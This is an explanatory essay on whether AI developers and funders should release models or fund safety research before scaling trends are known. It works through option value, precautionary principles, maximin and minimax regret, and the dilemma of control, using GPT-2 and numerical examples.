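# Acting before AI scaling trends were known, and the value of waiting for evidence

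## The decision, and three ways to make it

AI companies, their funders, and governments often have to decide whether to release a model, and how much to spend on making models safe, before anyone knows how much more capable the next, larger model will be.

OpenAI, a research laboratory, faced such a choice in February 2019. It had built GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any opening with paragraphs of English. On familiar topics, the results were plausible about half the time. AI researchers usually published their models, but OpenAI worried that people would use this one to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam, so it released a much smaller version and a technical paper and withheld the full model. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also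 hypothesized that more computing power and data would improve performance further. Nobody knew how much further, or what a model a hundred times larger would do.

### Language models and returns to scale

A language model predicts the next word in a stretch of text. To write, it adds the predicted word to the text and predicts again. It calculates each prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters, which training gradually changes to make the correct next word more likely. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages.

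Engineers also call the parameters weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly developers should publish models, describes them as the numbers that define a model's behaviour. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and a big enough computer can run the model. "Releasing" a model can therefore mean two things. The developer can publish the weights, so that anyone may run and change the model, which is then called open-weight. Or the developer can provide controlled access, keeping the weights and letting people use the model through an online service that the developer can monitor and switch off.

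Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts it at roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, or about nine billion operations per token for a model of GPT-2's size. Because the number of parameters is multiplied by the number of tokens, training a model ten times larger on ten times as much text takes a hundred times the compute.

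The developer is paying for the model's returns to scale, meaning how much better a model becomes when it has more parameters, data and computing power. Researchers usually measure "better" by the loss, a score for prediction error that is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, provided that data and compute do not limit the model. If that trend continues through a hundredfold increase in parameters, the loss drops to about 70% of its old value. Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats them as local fits to experiments and warns against reading them as universal theorems. The 0.95 figure came out eleven months after OpenAI had made its choice.

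Even with that figure, OpenAI would have known less than it needed to, because a loss is an average over all kinds of text and doesn't directly show what a model can do. OpenAI built the hundredfold larger model, GPT-3, the following year. It had 175 billion parameters, and Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on dozens of tasks in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. On one test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 out of 100 without seeing any worked examples, up from GPT-2's 55. It could add three-digit numbers, which nobody could have predicted from a curve of falling loss. It could often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its input, an ability that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes as mostly absent in GPT-2. It also wrote news articles that readers had trouble telling from human ones, and fake news was the first misuse OpenAI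 had listed in 2019.

### Two decisions on different clocks

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by an international panel of experts, there is no way to recall every copy or ensure that every copy receives safety updates. Withholding a model is much easier to reverse, because the developer can publish it later, but it isn't perfectly reversible. OpenAI said in its announcement that other researchers had the skill to reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result, so its refusal could do little more than delay publication.

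Funding safety research is a different sort of commitment because the work takes years to produce useful results and may be wasted. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm, and includes alignment (getting a model to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and testing. A team that starts early has to study the models that exist, so its results may be of little use if developers later build something quite different, and the money spent can't be recovered. But if the team waits until the danger is plain, it may finish after the dangerous models have arrived, and more funding can't make up for the lost years.

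"Waiting" is ambiguous because doing nothing has opposite effects in the two cases. A developer that does nothing about release keeps the model on its own computers, which protects the public, while a funder that does nothing about safety research leaves the protection unbuilt. A wait-and-see policy means postponing protection, not release.

### Precaution, wait-and-see and option value

Precaution means holding back a possibly harmful act, or paying for protection, before there is firm evidence of harm. The best argument for it is that when nobody can undo a harm, proof of the harm comes too late to be of use. The Gradient's article *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI at the time on the related grounds that AI research can make lasting progress only if researchers consider how people may misuse what they release. But withholding a model also prevents its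 good uses, and money spent against a danger that never comes could have gone elsewhere. The principle alone also doesn't specify how much suspicion is enough to act on, or when to stop holding back.

Someone who prefers to wait and see takes no protective step until harm or clear danger appears, expecting that correction will still be possible then. The best argument for this is that people can aim a remedy at a harm they have seen, whereas people who guess in advance adopt many remedies they will never need. Much of the academic reaction to GPT-2 leaned this way. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a day after the announcement that language researchers were largely negative, seeing nothing special in the model and no good reason to keep it private. If they were right about the danger, publishing and watching was the sensible course.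 But the policy assumes that correction stays possible, which is doubtful for published weights, because people can build defences against a model already in circulation but can't withdraw it.

Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open while information arrives. If two courses look equally good today, the one you can still change after learning more is worth more. The idea has a long history in economics. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, names three conditions under which it matters: uncertainty about future costs and benefits, an act that is hard to reverse, and the possibility of delay. The argument applies only when all three hold. Delay teaches nothing if no information is coming, and one may as well try an act that can be freely reversed. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 fits the idea closely. In May 2019 it published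 a version with 345 million parameters and shared the larger ones only with selected partners, so that people could assess the effects of each step before the next.

Option value can favour either waiting or acting at once, so it isn't a moderate form of precaution halfway between the other two approaches. An example of Pindyck's shows why. Suppose a government can spend $2 billion now to stop a pollutant, or wait ten years and find out whether the damage is low or high, with even odds. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours spending now, by $0.5 billion. But a government that spends now gives up the chance to learn that the damage is low and keep its money, and once Pindyck counts that chance, waiting is better by $87 million. He then keeps the method and the odds the same but has the pollution clear at 1% a year instead of 2%. The damage lasts longer, and acting at once is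 better than waiting by $162 million.

The flip happens because both the spending and the damage in the example are hard to undo. The risk of losing the money for good is a reason to wait, but the risk of permanent damage is a reason to act sooner. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, by Pommeret and Prieur, describes the same opposition, in which irreversible policy costs lead to less or later policy and irreversible damage has the opposite effect.

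Publishing an AI model's weights is harder to undo than withholding them, so option value is a reason to withhold them, as long as somebody will learn something from the delay and no rival publishes an equivalent model first. This objection to release is much weaker under controlled access, because the developer can withdraw the model, and releasing it may even be the quickest way to learn. Safety research is harder to judge, because neither the money spent on it nor the years lost by waiting can be recovered. The decision then depends on how soon dangerous models could arrive compared with how long the research takes. A modest early programme can also have option value, since a field with some trained people can expand much faster than one with none. All of these decisions depend on the size of the stakes and the odds as well as on reversibility.

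### Judging a decision before and after the fact

A good decision can turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students the case of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Allowing for those deaths, he would live at least another 13.8 years on average with the operation and 10 without it. The physician decides to operate. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician had the same information in both versions.

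That experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and found the same bias, but larger. Even among people who had said that outcomes should not count, ratings differed by 0.64 standard deviations depending on whether the patient survived.

The same error can make poor decisions look good. Someone who takes a one-in-ten chance of disaster three times still has a 73% chance of avoiding it, so a developer with a clean record may have been careful or just lucky.

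We therefore need to judge a decision in two separate ways: ex ante, by whether it was reasonable given what the deciders knew or could have found out at the time, and ex post, by what happened afterwards. For GPT-2, the ex ante judgment concerns the evidence OpenAI had on 14 February 2019 about misuse, imitators and larger models. Whether anyone did serious harm with the model after its publication is an ex post question, and the answer does not change how wise the original choice was.

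Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be informative. They compare a run of similar decisions to drawing cards from a deck of unknown make-up, where each card is evidence about the rest. Model releases form such a run. A developer in 2023 could learn from releases that had not happened when OpenAI made its decision in 2019, so the same policy could be reasonable at one date and careless at the other. Outcomes can also be a clue to what the deciders knew, which matters most when they have a motive to misreport it, as AI developers sometimes do. Half a year after the announcement, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers had called the withholding of GPT-2 a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

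### Timeline

- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model.
- November 2019: OpenAI publishes the full weights as the last step of its staged release.
- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws.
- May 2020: Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.
- November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT, a conversational service built on its later models, to the public.
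- April 2026: Anthropic, a rival developer, limits its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, gives the company's reason: the model is so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needs time to prepare.
- September 2026: OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported.

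## How economists put a value on waiting, 1974 to 2000

The idea that waiting has a value of its own came out of disputes over land. Suppose a public authority can dam a valley to generate electricity. It can estimate fairly well what the power is worth, but it has little idea how much people will value an unflooded valley in thirty years. Building the dam would destroy the valley permanently, but if the authority waits, it will know more later and can still build.

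Two papers from 1974 worked out how this asymmetry should affect the decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a tract of wild land that somebody wants to develop. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk, because the averages leave out a planner's ability to wait and respond to new information.

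Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older notion of option value, which was based on people's dislike of risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It equals the value of holding off when you will learn something and can act on it, minus the value of holding off when you will learn nothing.

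### Releasing a model that may be harmful

A developer that can publish a model's weights now or one period later has the same problem as the dam builder. Suppose release earns 10 in each period if the model is harmless. There is a 0.2 probability that the model is harmful, in which case release earns 10 in the first period but loses 60 in the second. A developer that waits learns which kind of model it has before the second period begins.

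| | Harmless (0.8) | Harmful (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 6 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, keep the model private | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now has an expected value of 10 + 8 − 12 = 6, so a developer choosing between now and never would release. Waiting gives up the first 10, but the developer then releases the model only if it proves harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is therefore better, even though releasing now has a positive expected value.

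The last row is there to show the quasi-option value. A developer that waited and learned nothing would face the same odds with only the second period left. Releasing then would be worth 8 − 12 = −4, so the developer would keep the model private and earn nothing. The quasi-option value is therefore 8 − 0 = 8.

The later benefit of 10 doesn't affect the choice between releasing now and waiting, because a harmless model provides it either way. A developer who argues for immediate release by citing all the good the model will do over the years is therefore counting benefits that a short delay wouldn't lose. Releasing now is better only if the first-period benefit, here 10, exceeds the expected harm that waiting avoids (0.2 × 60 = 12). *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that investors should commit only when deferring costs more than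 the information from waiting is worth.

The result is sensitive to the probability of harm. With the other numbers fixed, release wins if that probability is below one in six. Someone who puts it at 15% should release and someone who puts it at 20% should wait, and in 2019 nobody could have told those two estimates apart. (When people can't agree on probabilities at all, they may turn to rules that do without them, such as maximin and minimax regret.)

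The value of waiting also depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose a period of testing catches only some harmful models and never raises a false alarm. The developer will release the harmful models it misses, so waiting is worth 8 minus 12 times the share missed. This exceeds the 6 from releasing at once only if testing catches more than 83% of harmful models. At that rate, a model that passes still has a 4% chance of being harmful. False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. If the tests catch every harmful model but also flag more than a quarter of the harmless ones, the developer does better to release at once.

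The usefulness of a delay depends on the testing done during it, and some harms may show up only in real use. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* uses the example of genetically modified organisms to show that the argument for holding back can disappear when only an irreversible step produces information.

Controlled access changes the calculation more than any of this. Suppose the developer can withdraw the model when it learns the truth, and that withdrawal prevents all the later harm. Releasing now is then worth 10 + 8 = 18, far more than waiting. Release still beats waiting as long as withdrawal prevents more than a sixth of the harm. Almost the only reason to wait in this example is that the developer can't take the weights back.

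### The investor's version

Firms face a similar choice when they build factories. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), a working paper, points out that most investment spending is largely irreversible and that firms can usually delay it. The textbook rule was to invest whenever the expected benefits exceeded the cost. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) let the benefits and the cost fluctuate randomly and derived the best time to invest. In their simulations with reasonable parameter values, it was best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost.

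A doubling sounds like a lot, but it comes out of a simple formula. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, derived it for a government deciding when to pay $2 billion to stop a pollutant permanently. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and this figure drifts randomly, with no trend. If it were certain to stay where it is, the government should act once it exceeds $16. Uncertainty multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where

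γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future sums count for less, and σ measures how much the damage figure fluctuates in a year. With r at 4% and σ at 20%, 2r/σ² is 2, so γ is ½ + √2.25 = 2. The multiplier is also 2, which raises the threshold from $16 to $32.

At the current damage of $20, acting would bring a net gain of $0.5 billion. But acting now would use up the right to act later, which is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait. At $32, the gain from acting and the right to act later are both worth $2 billion, and there is no longer any reason to wait. Doubling σ to 40% raises this threshold to almost $60, nearly three times the current damage.

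Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) spread this approach, which left economists with two measures called option value. Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, while the Dixit–Pindyck value measures the net gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with having to choose now or never. Fisher (1997) examined how the two are related in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, and Traeger (2014) worked out the exact relation in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*.

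In the release example, the quasi-option value is 8 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 8 − 6 = 2. A large quasi-option value isn't enough to justify waiting. If the first-period benefit rises from 10 to 13, releasing now is worth 9, which is more than waiting is worth. The Dixit–Pindyck value then falls to zero, although the quasi-option value is still 8.

### Paying for safety research that may not be needed

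In safety research, the irreversible act is spending the money. Suppose a research programme costs 4. There is a 0.2 probability that the danger is real, in which case a programme started now prevents 30 of harm. Otherwise, the money is wasted. A funder that waits learns whether the danger is real and pays only if it is, but a late programme prevents only a share s of that harm.

| | No danger (0.8) | Real danger (0.2) | Expected value |
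|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | −4 | 30 − 4 = 26 | 2 |
| Wait, then start if the danger is real | 0 | 30s − 4 | 6s − 0.8 |

Starting now is worth 0.2 × 30 − 4 = 2. Waiting is worth 6s − 0.8, where s is the share of full protection that a late start gives, so waiting is better if s is above about 47%. Waiting is worth 5.2 if a late start gives full protection, but only 1 if it gives 30%.

This is the formal case for waiting, and it is respectable. Most feared dangers in the example never materialise, and a funder that waits avoids paying for research against them. It has to weigh the expected saving, 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, against the protection lost by starting late. A funder can accept that the danger is possible, and that research against it would pay for itself on average, and still conclude that the research should start later.

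The argument for waiting fails when a late start provides too little of the protection that an early start would. The share needed depends on the odds. If the danger is as likely as not, waiting is better only if a late start keeps at least 87% of the protection. The funder also has to recognise the danger in time. Even if a late start would keep 80% of the protection, well above the 47% threshold, starting now is still better if the funder recognises the danger in time in fewer than half of the cases where it is real. A funder who prefers to wait is therefore predicting both how fast research can go and how visible the danger will be beforehand, and both are hard to predict for models that don't exist yet.

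The case for early research is stronger if some of it would be useful anyway. If half the money buys something of value even when there is no danger, starting now is worth 3.6, and the late programme has to deliver 73% of the protection to match that. Pindyck found the same thing in his pollution example. Waiting ten years was worth $87 million more than acting at once if the government could recover none of its spending, but acting at once was worth $98 million more if it could recover 90% by reversing the policy. Being able to recover spending reduces the loss if the policy turns out to be a mistake, which favours trying it early.

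The funder may also be able to start small. Suppose it spends 1 now on training a few people, which raises the share that a late programme can deliver from 30% to 80%, and pays the other 3 only if the danger proves real. This is worth 0.2 × (24 − 3) − 1 = 3.2, compared with 2 for the full programme now and 1 for waiting without preparation. Whether a small team would make that much difference is an empirical question, but an all-or-nothing comparison leaves this option out.

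### Opposed irreversibilities in the climate debate

Climate economists spent much of the 1990s on this conflict between lasting harm and wasted spending. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for about 120 years, so emissions do damage long after they stop. But a utility that has scrapped a coal plant or bought new equipment can't get its money back.

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning seemed to imply that governments that expect to learn how bad warming will be should emit less now to keep their options open. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, set out the opposite possibility, that they should invest less in pollution control now to avoid sinking money into equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. Kolstad had already modelled the conflict in 1992. Faster learning lowered initial emissions when cutting them involved no sunk costs, but could raise or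 lower them when some of the costs were sunk.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet the known conditions under which the prospect of learning more would justify cutting emissions more now. They then added learning to an existing empirical model of warming and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information meant cutting emissions less now.

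Times Higher Education, a British weekly, reported this as a claim that cutting emissions would damage the economy and that increasing them might even be beneficial. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion about whether emissions cuts should be larger when people expect to learn more or when they don't. Large cuts could be justified in both cases. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. Expecting to know more next year may justify spending somewhat less on safety now without justifying spending nothing.

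In a 1998 paper, published in a journal in 2000, Pindyck favored delay. In his model, greater uncertainty always means waiting longer before adopting a policy to cut emissions. A government that adopts the policy commits itself to lower emissions, and their cost, from then on, while one that waits another month adds only a month's pollution. He acknowledged that treating all the costs as sunk may be extreme.

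In Pindyck's later two-period example, the yearly damage per ton will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with even odds. When he widens the range to $0 and $40, which leaves the average at $20, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million, even though the worst case is now worse. If damage turns out to be high, the government will have the policy in place after ten years whether or not it acted early, so acting early changes only the pollution of those first ten years. But if damage turns out to be zero, a government that acted early has wasted all the money it spent. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle" because the chance of good news drives the value of waiting.

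That reasoning holds only if there is still time to act after bad news arrives. In the example, ten years of pollution does limited damage, and the policy works just as well when adopted late. Safety research may be different, because the last month of delay could cause the entire loss.

Pindyck's argument can support postponing safety research, but it can also support postponing the release of a model's weights. Publishing the weights is a permanent commitment, while keeping them private for another month gives up only that month's benefits. Greater uncertainty about the harm is therefore a reason to withhold them for longer. Anyone who cites the argument for one kind of delay should explain why it doesn't also apply to the other.

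### When expecting to learn is a reason for caution

The conditions that the Ulphs tested come from Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). Epstein compared two people who face the same decision with the same initial beliefs and differ only in how much they expect to learn before their next choice. He asked how this difference should affect what they do today.

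Suppose someone must either commit fully and irreversibly or wait. Evidence that arrives after they commit is of no use to them, so the prospect of better evidence doesn't change the value of committing. It can only increase the value of waiting. So if waiting is right when the expected evidence is poor, it is still right when the expected evidence is better.

This favours keeping options open. That means keeping model weights private, but it also means holding back money for safety research if starting the research later would be just as effective.

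Most decisions are matters of degree, though. In Epstein's example, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways now and how much later, and can never turn a highway back into a farm. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that people define irreversibility poorly, since any loss is in a sense irreversible. The word has a definite meaning in Epstein's model, where today's choice limits what the planner can choose tomorrow.

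His general test uses the fact that better evidence spreads beliefs out without changing their average. Someone who thinks a danger is 20% likely might move to 10% or 30% after weak evidence, with equal chances. Perfect evidence would move them to 0% with a chance of four in five and to 100% with a chance of one in five. The average is 20% in both cases.

The later value of leaving one more acre unpaved depends on the evidence. If the evidence favours highways, the planner will pave the acre anyway, so having kept it adds nothing. If it favours farms, the acre is valuable, and more so the stronger the evidence. Plotted against the planner's beliefs, the acre's value is a convex curve, flat at first and then sloping upwards. Better evidence spreads out the beliefs the planner might end up with, and because the curve is convex, this raises the acre's average value. The planner should therefore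 pave less today.

Epstein proved a general result about how the prospect of better evidence affects the amount worth holding back today. It is a reason to hold back more if the later value of an extra unit held back is convex in beliefs, and less if that value is concave. If the value is neither convex nor concave, the effect depends on the particular evidence.

The bend also shows that evidence is a reason to hold back only if it might move the planner from one side of the bend to the other. Merging two findings makes no difference to today's decision if both would lead the planner to pave more, or if both would lead the planner to stop. By the same logic, a developer gains nothing by delaying a release for a test whose result wouldn't change its plans.

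Epstein's counterexample is saving money. Spending is irreversible, so a saver who expects to learn which investments will pay has a reason to keep more money to invest. But better information also makes the saver richer on average, which is a reason to spend more now. The balance depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to someone as they get richer. Better information leads to more saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, leads to less if it is above 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

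Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this method to precaution. They imagined a product that is useful today but may prove toxic, with damage that depends on the total amount consumed over time. Two societies face the same risk, but only one expects scientists to find out how toxic the product is. They asked whether that society should consume less of it now than the other.

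It should if its prudence is more than twice its risk aversion. Both come from the utility function v, which converts consumption into well-being. Risk aversion is −v″/v′ and measures how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence is −v‴/v″ and measures how much they set aside when the future becomes riskier. If relative risk aversion is a constant R, as is commonly assumed, risk aversion at consumption c is R/c and prudence is (R + 1)/c. Prudence is more than twice risk aversion only when R is below 1, the same dividing line as in Epstein's savings problem.

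The reason is again that two effects conflict. A society that expects better knowledge is better off on average, so it has less reason to worry. But it will also consume a lot if the news is good, and its future well-being will vary more with the news. A prudent society prepares for that variation by consuming less now.

Gollier and colleagues worked through an example with two equally likely levels of toxicity, in which the evidence ranged from useless to good enough to move the odds to 70–30. With a risk-aversion parameter of 0.5, better evidence cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4. When they also made it impossible to remove the accumulated product faster than it naturally decays, consumption fell below 2. With a parameter of 2 and no limit on removal, better evidence raised consumption.

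Nobody knows whether real societies are above or below this threshold. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, and it would take a value of around 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. If the true value is anywhere near 30, expected learning is a reason for less caution in their model, unless irreversibility outweighs the effect. They also showed that there is no general answer outside one family of utility functions, because some risks and kinds of evidence call for more caution and others for less. They could find a clear rule only by restricting the risk, for instance to one that is small or has only two possible outcomes.

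The climate case is ambiguous for much the same reason. Irreversibility in Epstein's sense affects a government only if it might one day want to remove more carbon dioxide than it emits, which Gollier and colleagues thought unlikely. Emissions matter mainly because they accumulate and make the future worse, and the prospect of learning more about that harm can justify either higher or lower emissions now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that expected learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised, but it agrees that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

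Publishing a model's weights is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing case because no later choice can take them back, and the argument for waiting is strongest there. His simple result doesn't cover choices of degree, such as how many people to admit to a service or how much to spend on safety this year. For those, whether expected learning favors more caution or less depends on how fast harm accumulates with use and how much worse one large loss is than several small ones. A developer has to estimate both before citing expected learning as a reason for either.

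## Precaution and regret when probabilities are not agreed

Calculating an option value requires a probability of harm, and nobody in 2019 could supply one for GPT-2. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because they have records of many houses, but OpenAI had no comparable record of harm from earlier models.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know the chances of each outcome, as with dice or fire insurance. Under uncertainty, now often called Knightian uncertainty, they have no sound basis for assigning chances. Under deep uncertainty, the people deciding don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. The definition in *Shaping the next one hundred years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) also includes disagreement about how actions lead to outcomes and how good or bad those outcomes are. The argument over GPT-2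 involved deep uncertainty, because people disagreed about how much models would improve with scale, how likely misuse was, and how much open publication was worth.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Environmental lawmakers had already faced this problem. The *Rio Declaration*, from a 1992 United Nations conference, contains the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle. Governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This removes an excuse for inaction but doesn't specify how much protection to buy.

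A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists went further at a meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would be neither serious nor irreversible. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

Under the Rio version, doubts about whether a model is dangerous don't excuse an AI developer from inexpensive safeguards, such as letting outsiders test it before release. Under the Wingspread version, the developer has to show that the model is safe. How hard that is depends on the standard of proof. If the standard is proof that the model will do no harm, nobody could have met it in 2019 for a program able to write about almost anything.

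### The charge that precaution forbids everything

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before spending any money. He rejects the strong version because it gives no direction. Every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until it is proven safe leaves patients exposed to the disease. A developer that withholds a model skilled at finding security flaws also withholds it from the people who would fix them.

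Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones, and tend to assume that nature is benign. He wants regulators to consider all the effects of a decision, and in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005) he recommends balancing costs against benefits. But that balancing requires probabilities, which regulators don't have under deep uncertainty.

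Defenders of precaution have a partial answer in the Wingspread text, which calls for examining all the alternatives, including no action, but doesn't explain how to compare them. In *A core precautionary principle*, Gardiner (2006) tried to fill this gap by limiting the principle to cases where it makes sense to use maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner took three conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls: the deciders have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and the other choices could lead to outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can block an action, or a precaution, by inventing a far-fetched catastrophe.

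These conditions address the objection that the principle is paralyzing, but they also make it apply much less often. GPT-2 met the first condition. Whether it met the others is doubtful, because researchers cared a good deal about what they could do with the model, and a flood of spam and fake news would have been bad but survivable. The case for maximin is stronger if a model could plausibly help someone cause a catastrophe.

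Some philosophers doubt that any single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a collection of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that it makes little sense to rank such practices from weak to strong. For the weak version, Sunstein also suggests a set of graded responses. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

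### Maximin and minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage set out a less pessimistic rule, minimax regret, which is to choose the act whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what an act yields and what the best act would have yielded in the same circumstances. Neither this rule nor maximin uses probabilities, so both can be applied to the release example without the 20% estimate.

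| | Harmless | Harmful | Worst payoff | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Maximin rules out releasing now but leaves a tie between waiting and never releasing, because the worst outcome of each is 0. Waiting is the sensible choice between them because it does better if the model is harmless and no worse if it is harmful. Under minimax regret, waiting is the best option without a tie-break, because it has the smallest maximum regret, which is the 10 the developer gives up in the first period.

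The answer changes if the developer learns nothing by waiting. Releasing after an uninformative delay yields 10 or −60, which is worse than releasing at once in both columns. The only other choice is to keep the model private, which yields 0 either way. Maximin and minimax regret now both favour never releasing, so an uninformative pause becomes permanent. Maximin favours this however much good the model might do, but minimax regret switches to release if a harmless model would be worth more than 50.

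When waiting does reveal whether the model is harmful, the rules also differ in how large an immediate benefit would justify release. With a first-period benefit of b, a developer that waits has a regret of b if the model is harmless, while one that releases has a regret of 60 − b if it is harmful. Minimax regret therefore favours release when b exceeds 30. Maximin favours it only when b exceeds 60, because at lower values release could end in a loss. Maximising expected value with a 20% chance of harm favours release when b exceeds 12.

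The same calculation gives a threshold of 30 if the chance of harm is 50%, which matches minimax regret in this example, and 60 if harm is certain, which matches maximin. So a developer that adopts either rule to avoid arguing about probabilities is in effect assuming a particular probability of harm.

Maximin also handles imperfect tests badly. Suppose testing misses a known share m of harmful models, so that waiting has an expected payoff of −60m if the model is harmful. If m is above zero, even one in a million, maximin favours never releasing the model. Minimax regret still favours waiting as long as testing misses less than a third of harmful models.

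But minimax regret also has a flaw, because adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Take the case where waiting provides no new information and the rule favours never releasing over releasing now. Suppose we add a reckless third option, such as also publishing a much more powerful model, which is worth 60 if all goes well and −100 if it doesn't. The greatest regret from never releasing rises from 20 to 60, while the greatest regret from releasing now stays at 50. The rule therefore switches to releasing the original model, although it still rejects the reckless option. This means that whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result.

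Both rules also depend on which harms people include, as Sunstein's objection would suggest. The table assumes that never releasing is safe. If a rival would publish an equally harmful model in the second period anyway, holding back leads to −60 in the harmful case. Releasing now is then best in both columns, so neither rule gives a reason to wait.

Even good probabilities might not settle these disputes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is that people who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the odds are clear, and Buchak thinks this is the better foundation for precaution. If Buchak is right, two people could agree on the chance that a model is harmful and still disagree about releasing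 it.

### The dilemma of control

Waiting for evidence helps only if people can still change course once they have it. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, argued in 1980 that they often can't. Genus and Stirling quote his statement of the problem in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, people could control a technology, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", partly because so much else depends on the technology by then.

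Collingridge favoured decisions that are cheap to correct. He defined a decision's control cost as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken, and advised choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody knows the control cost in advance. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, and technologies whose errors come to light quickly and do little damage. His examples of the opposite were nuclear power, the US space shuttle and large irrigation schemes, which took years to build, needed a lot of capital and relied on specialised infrastructure.

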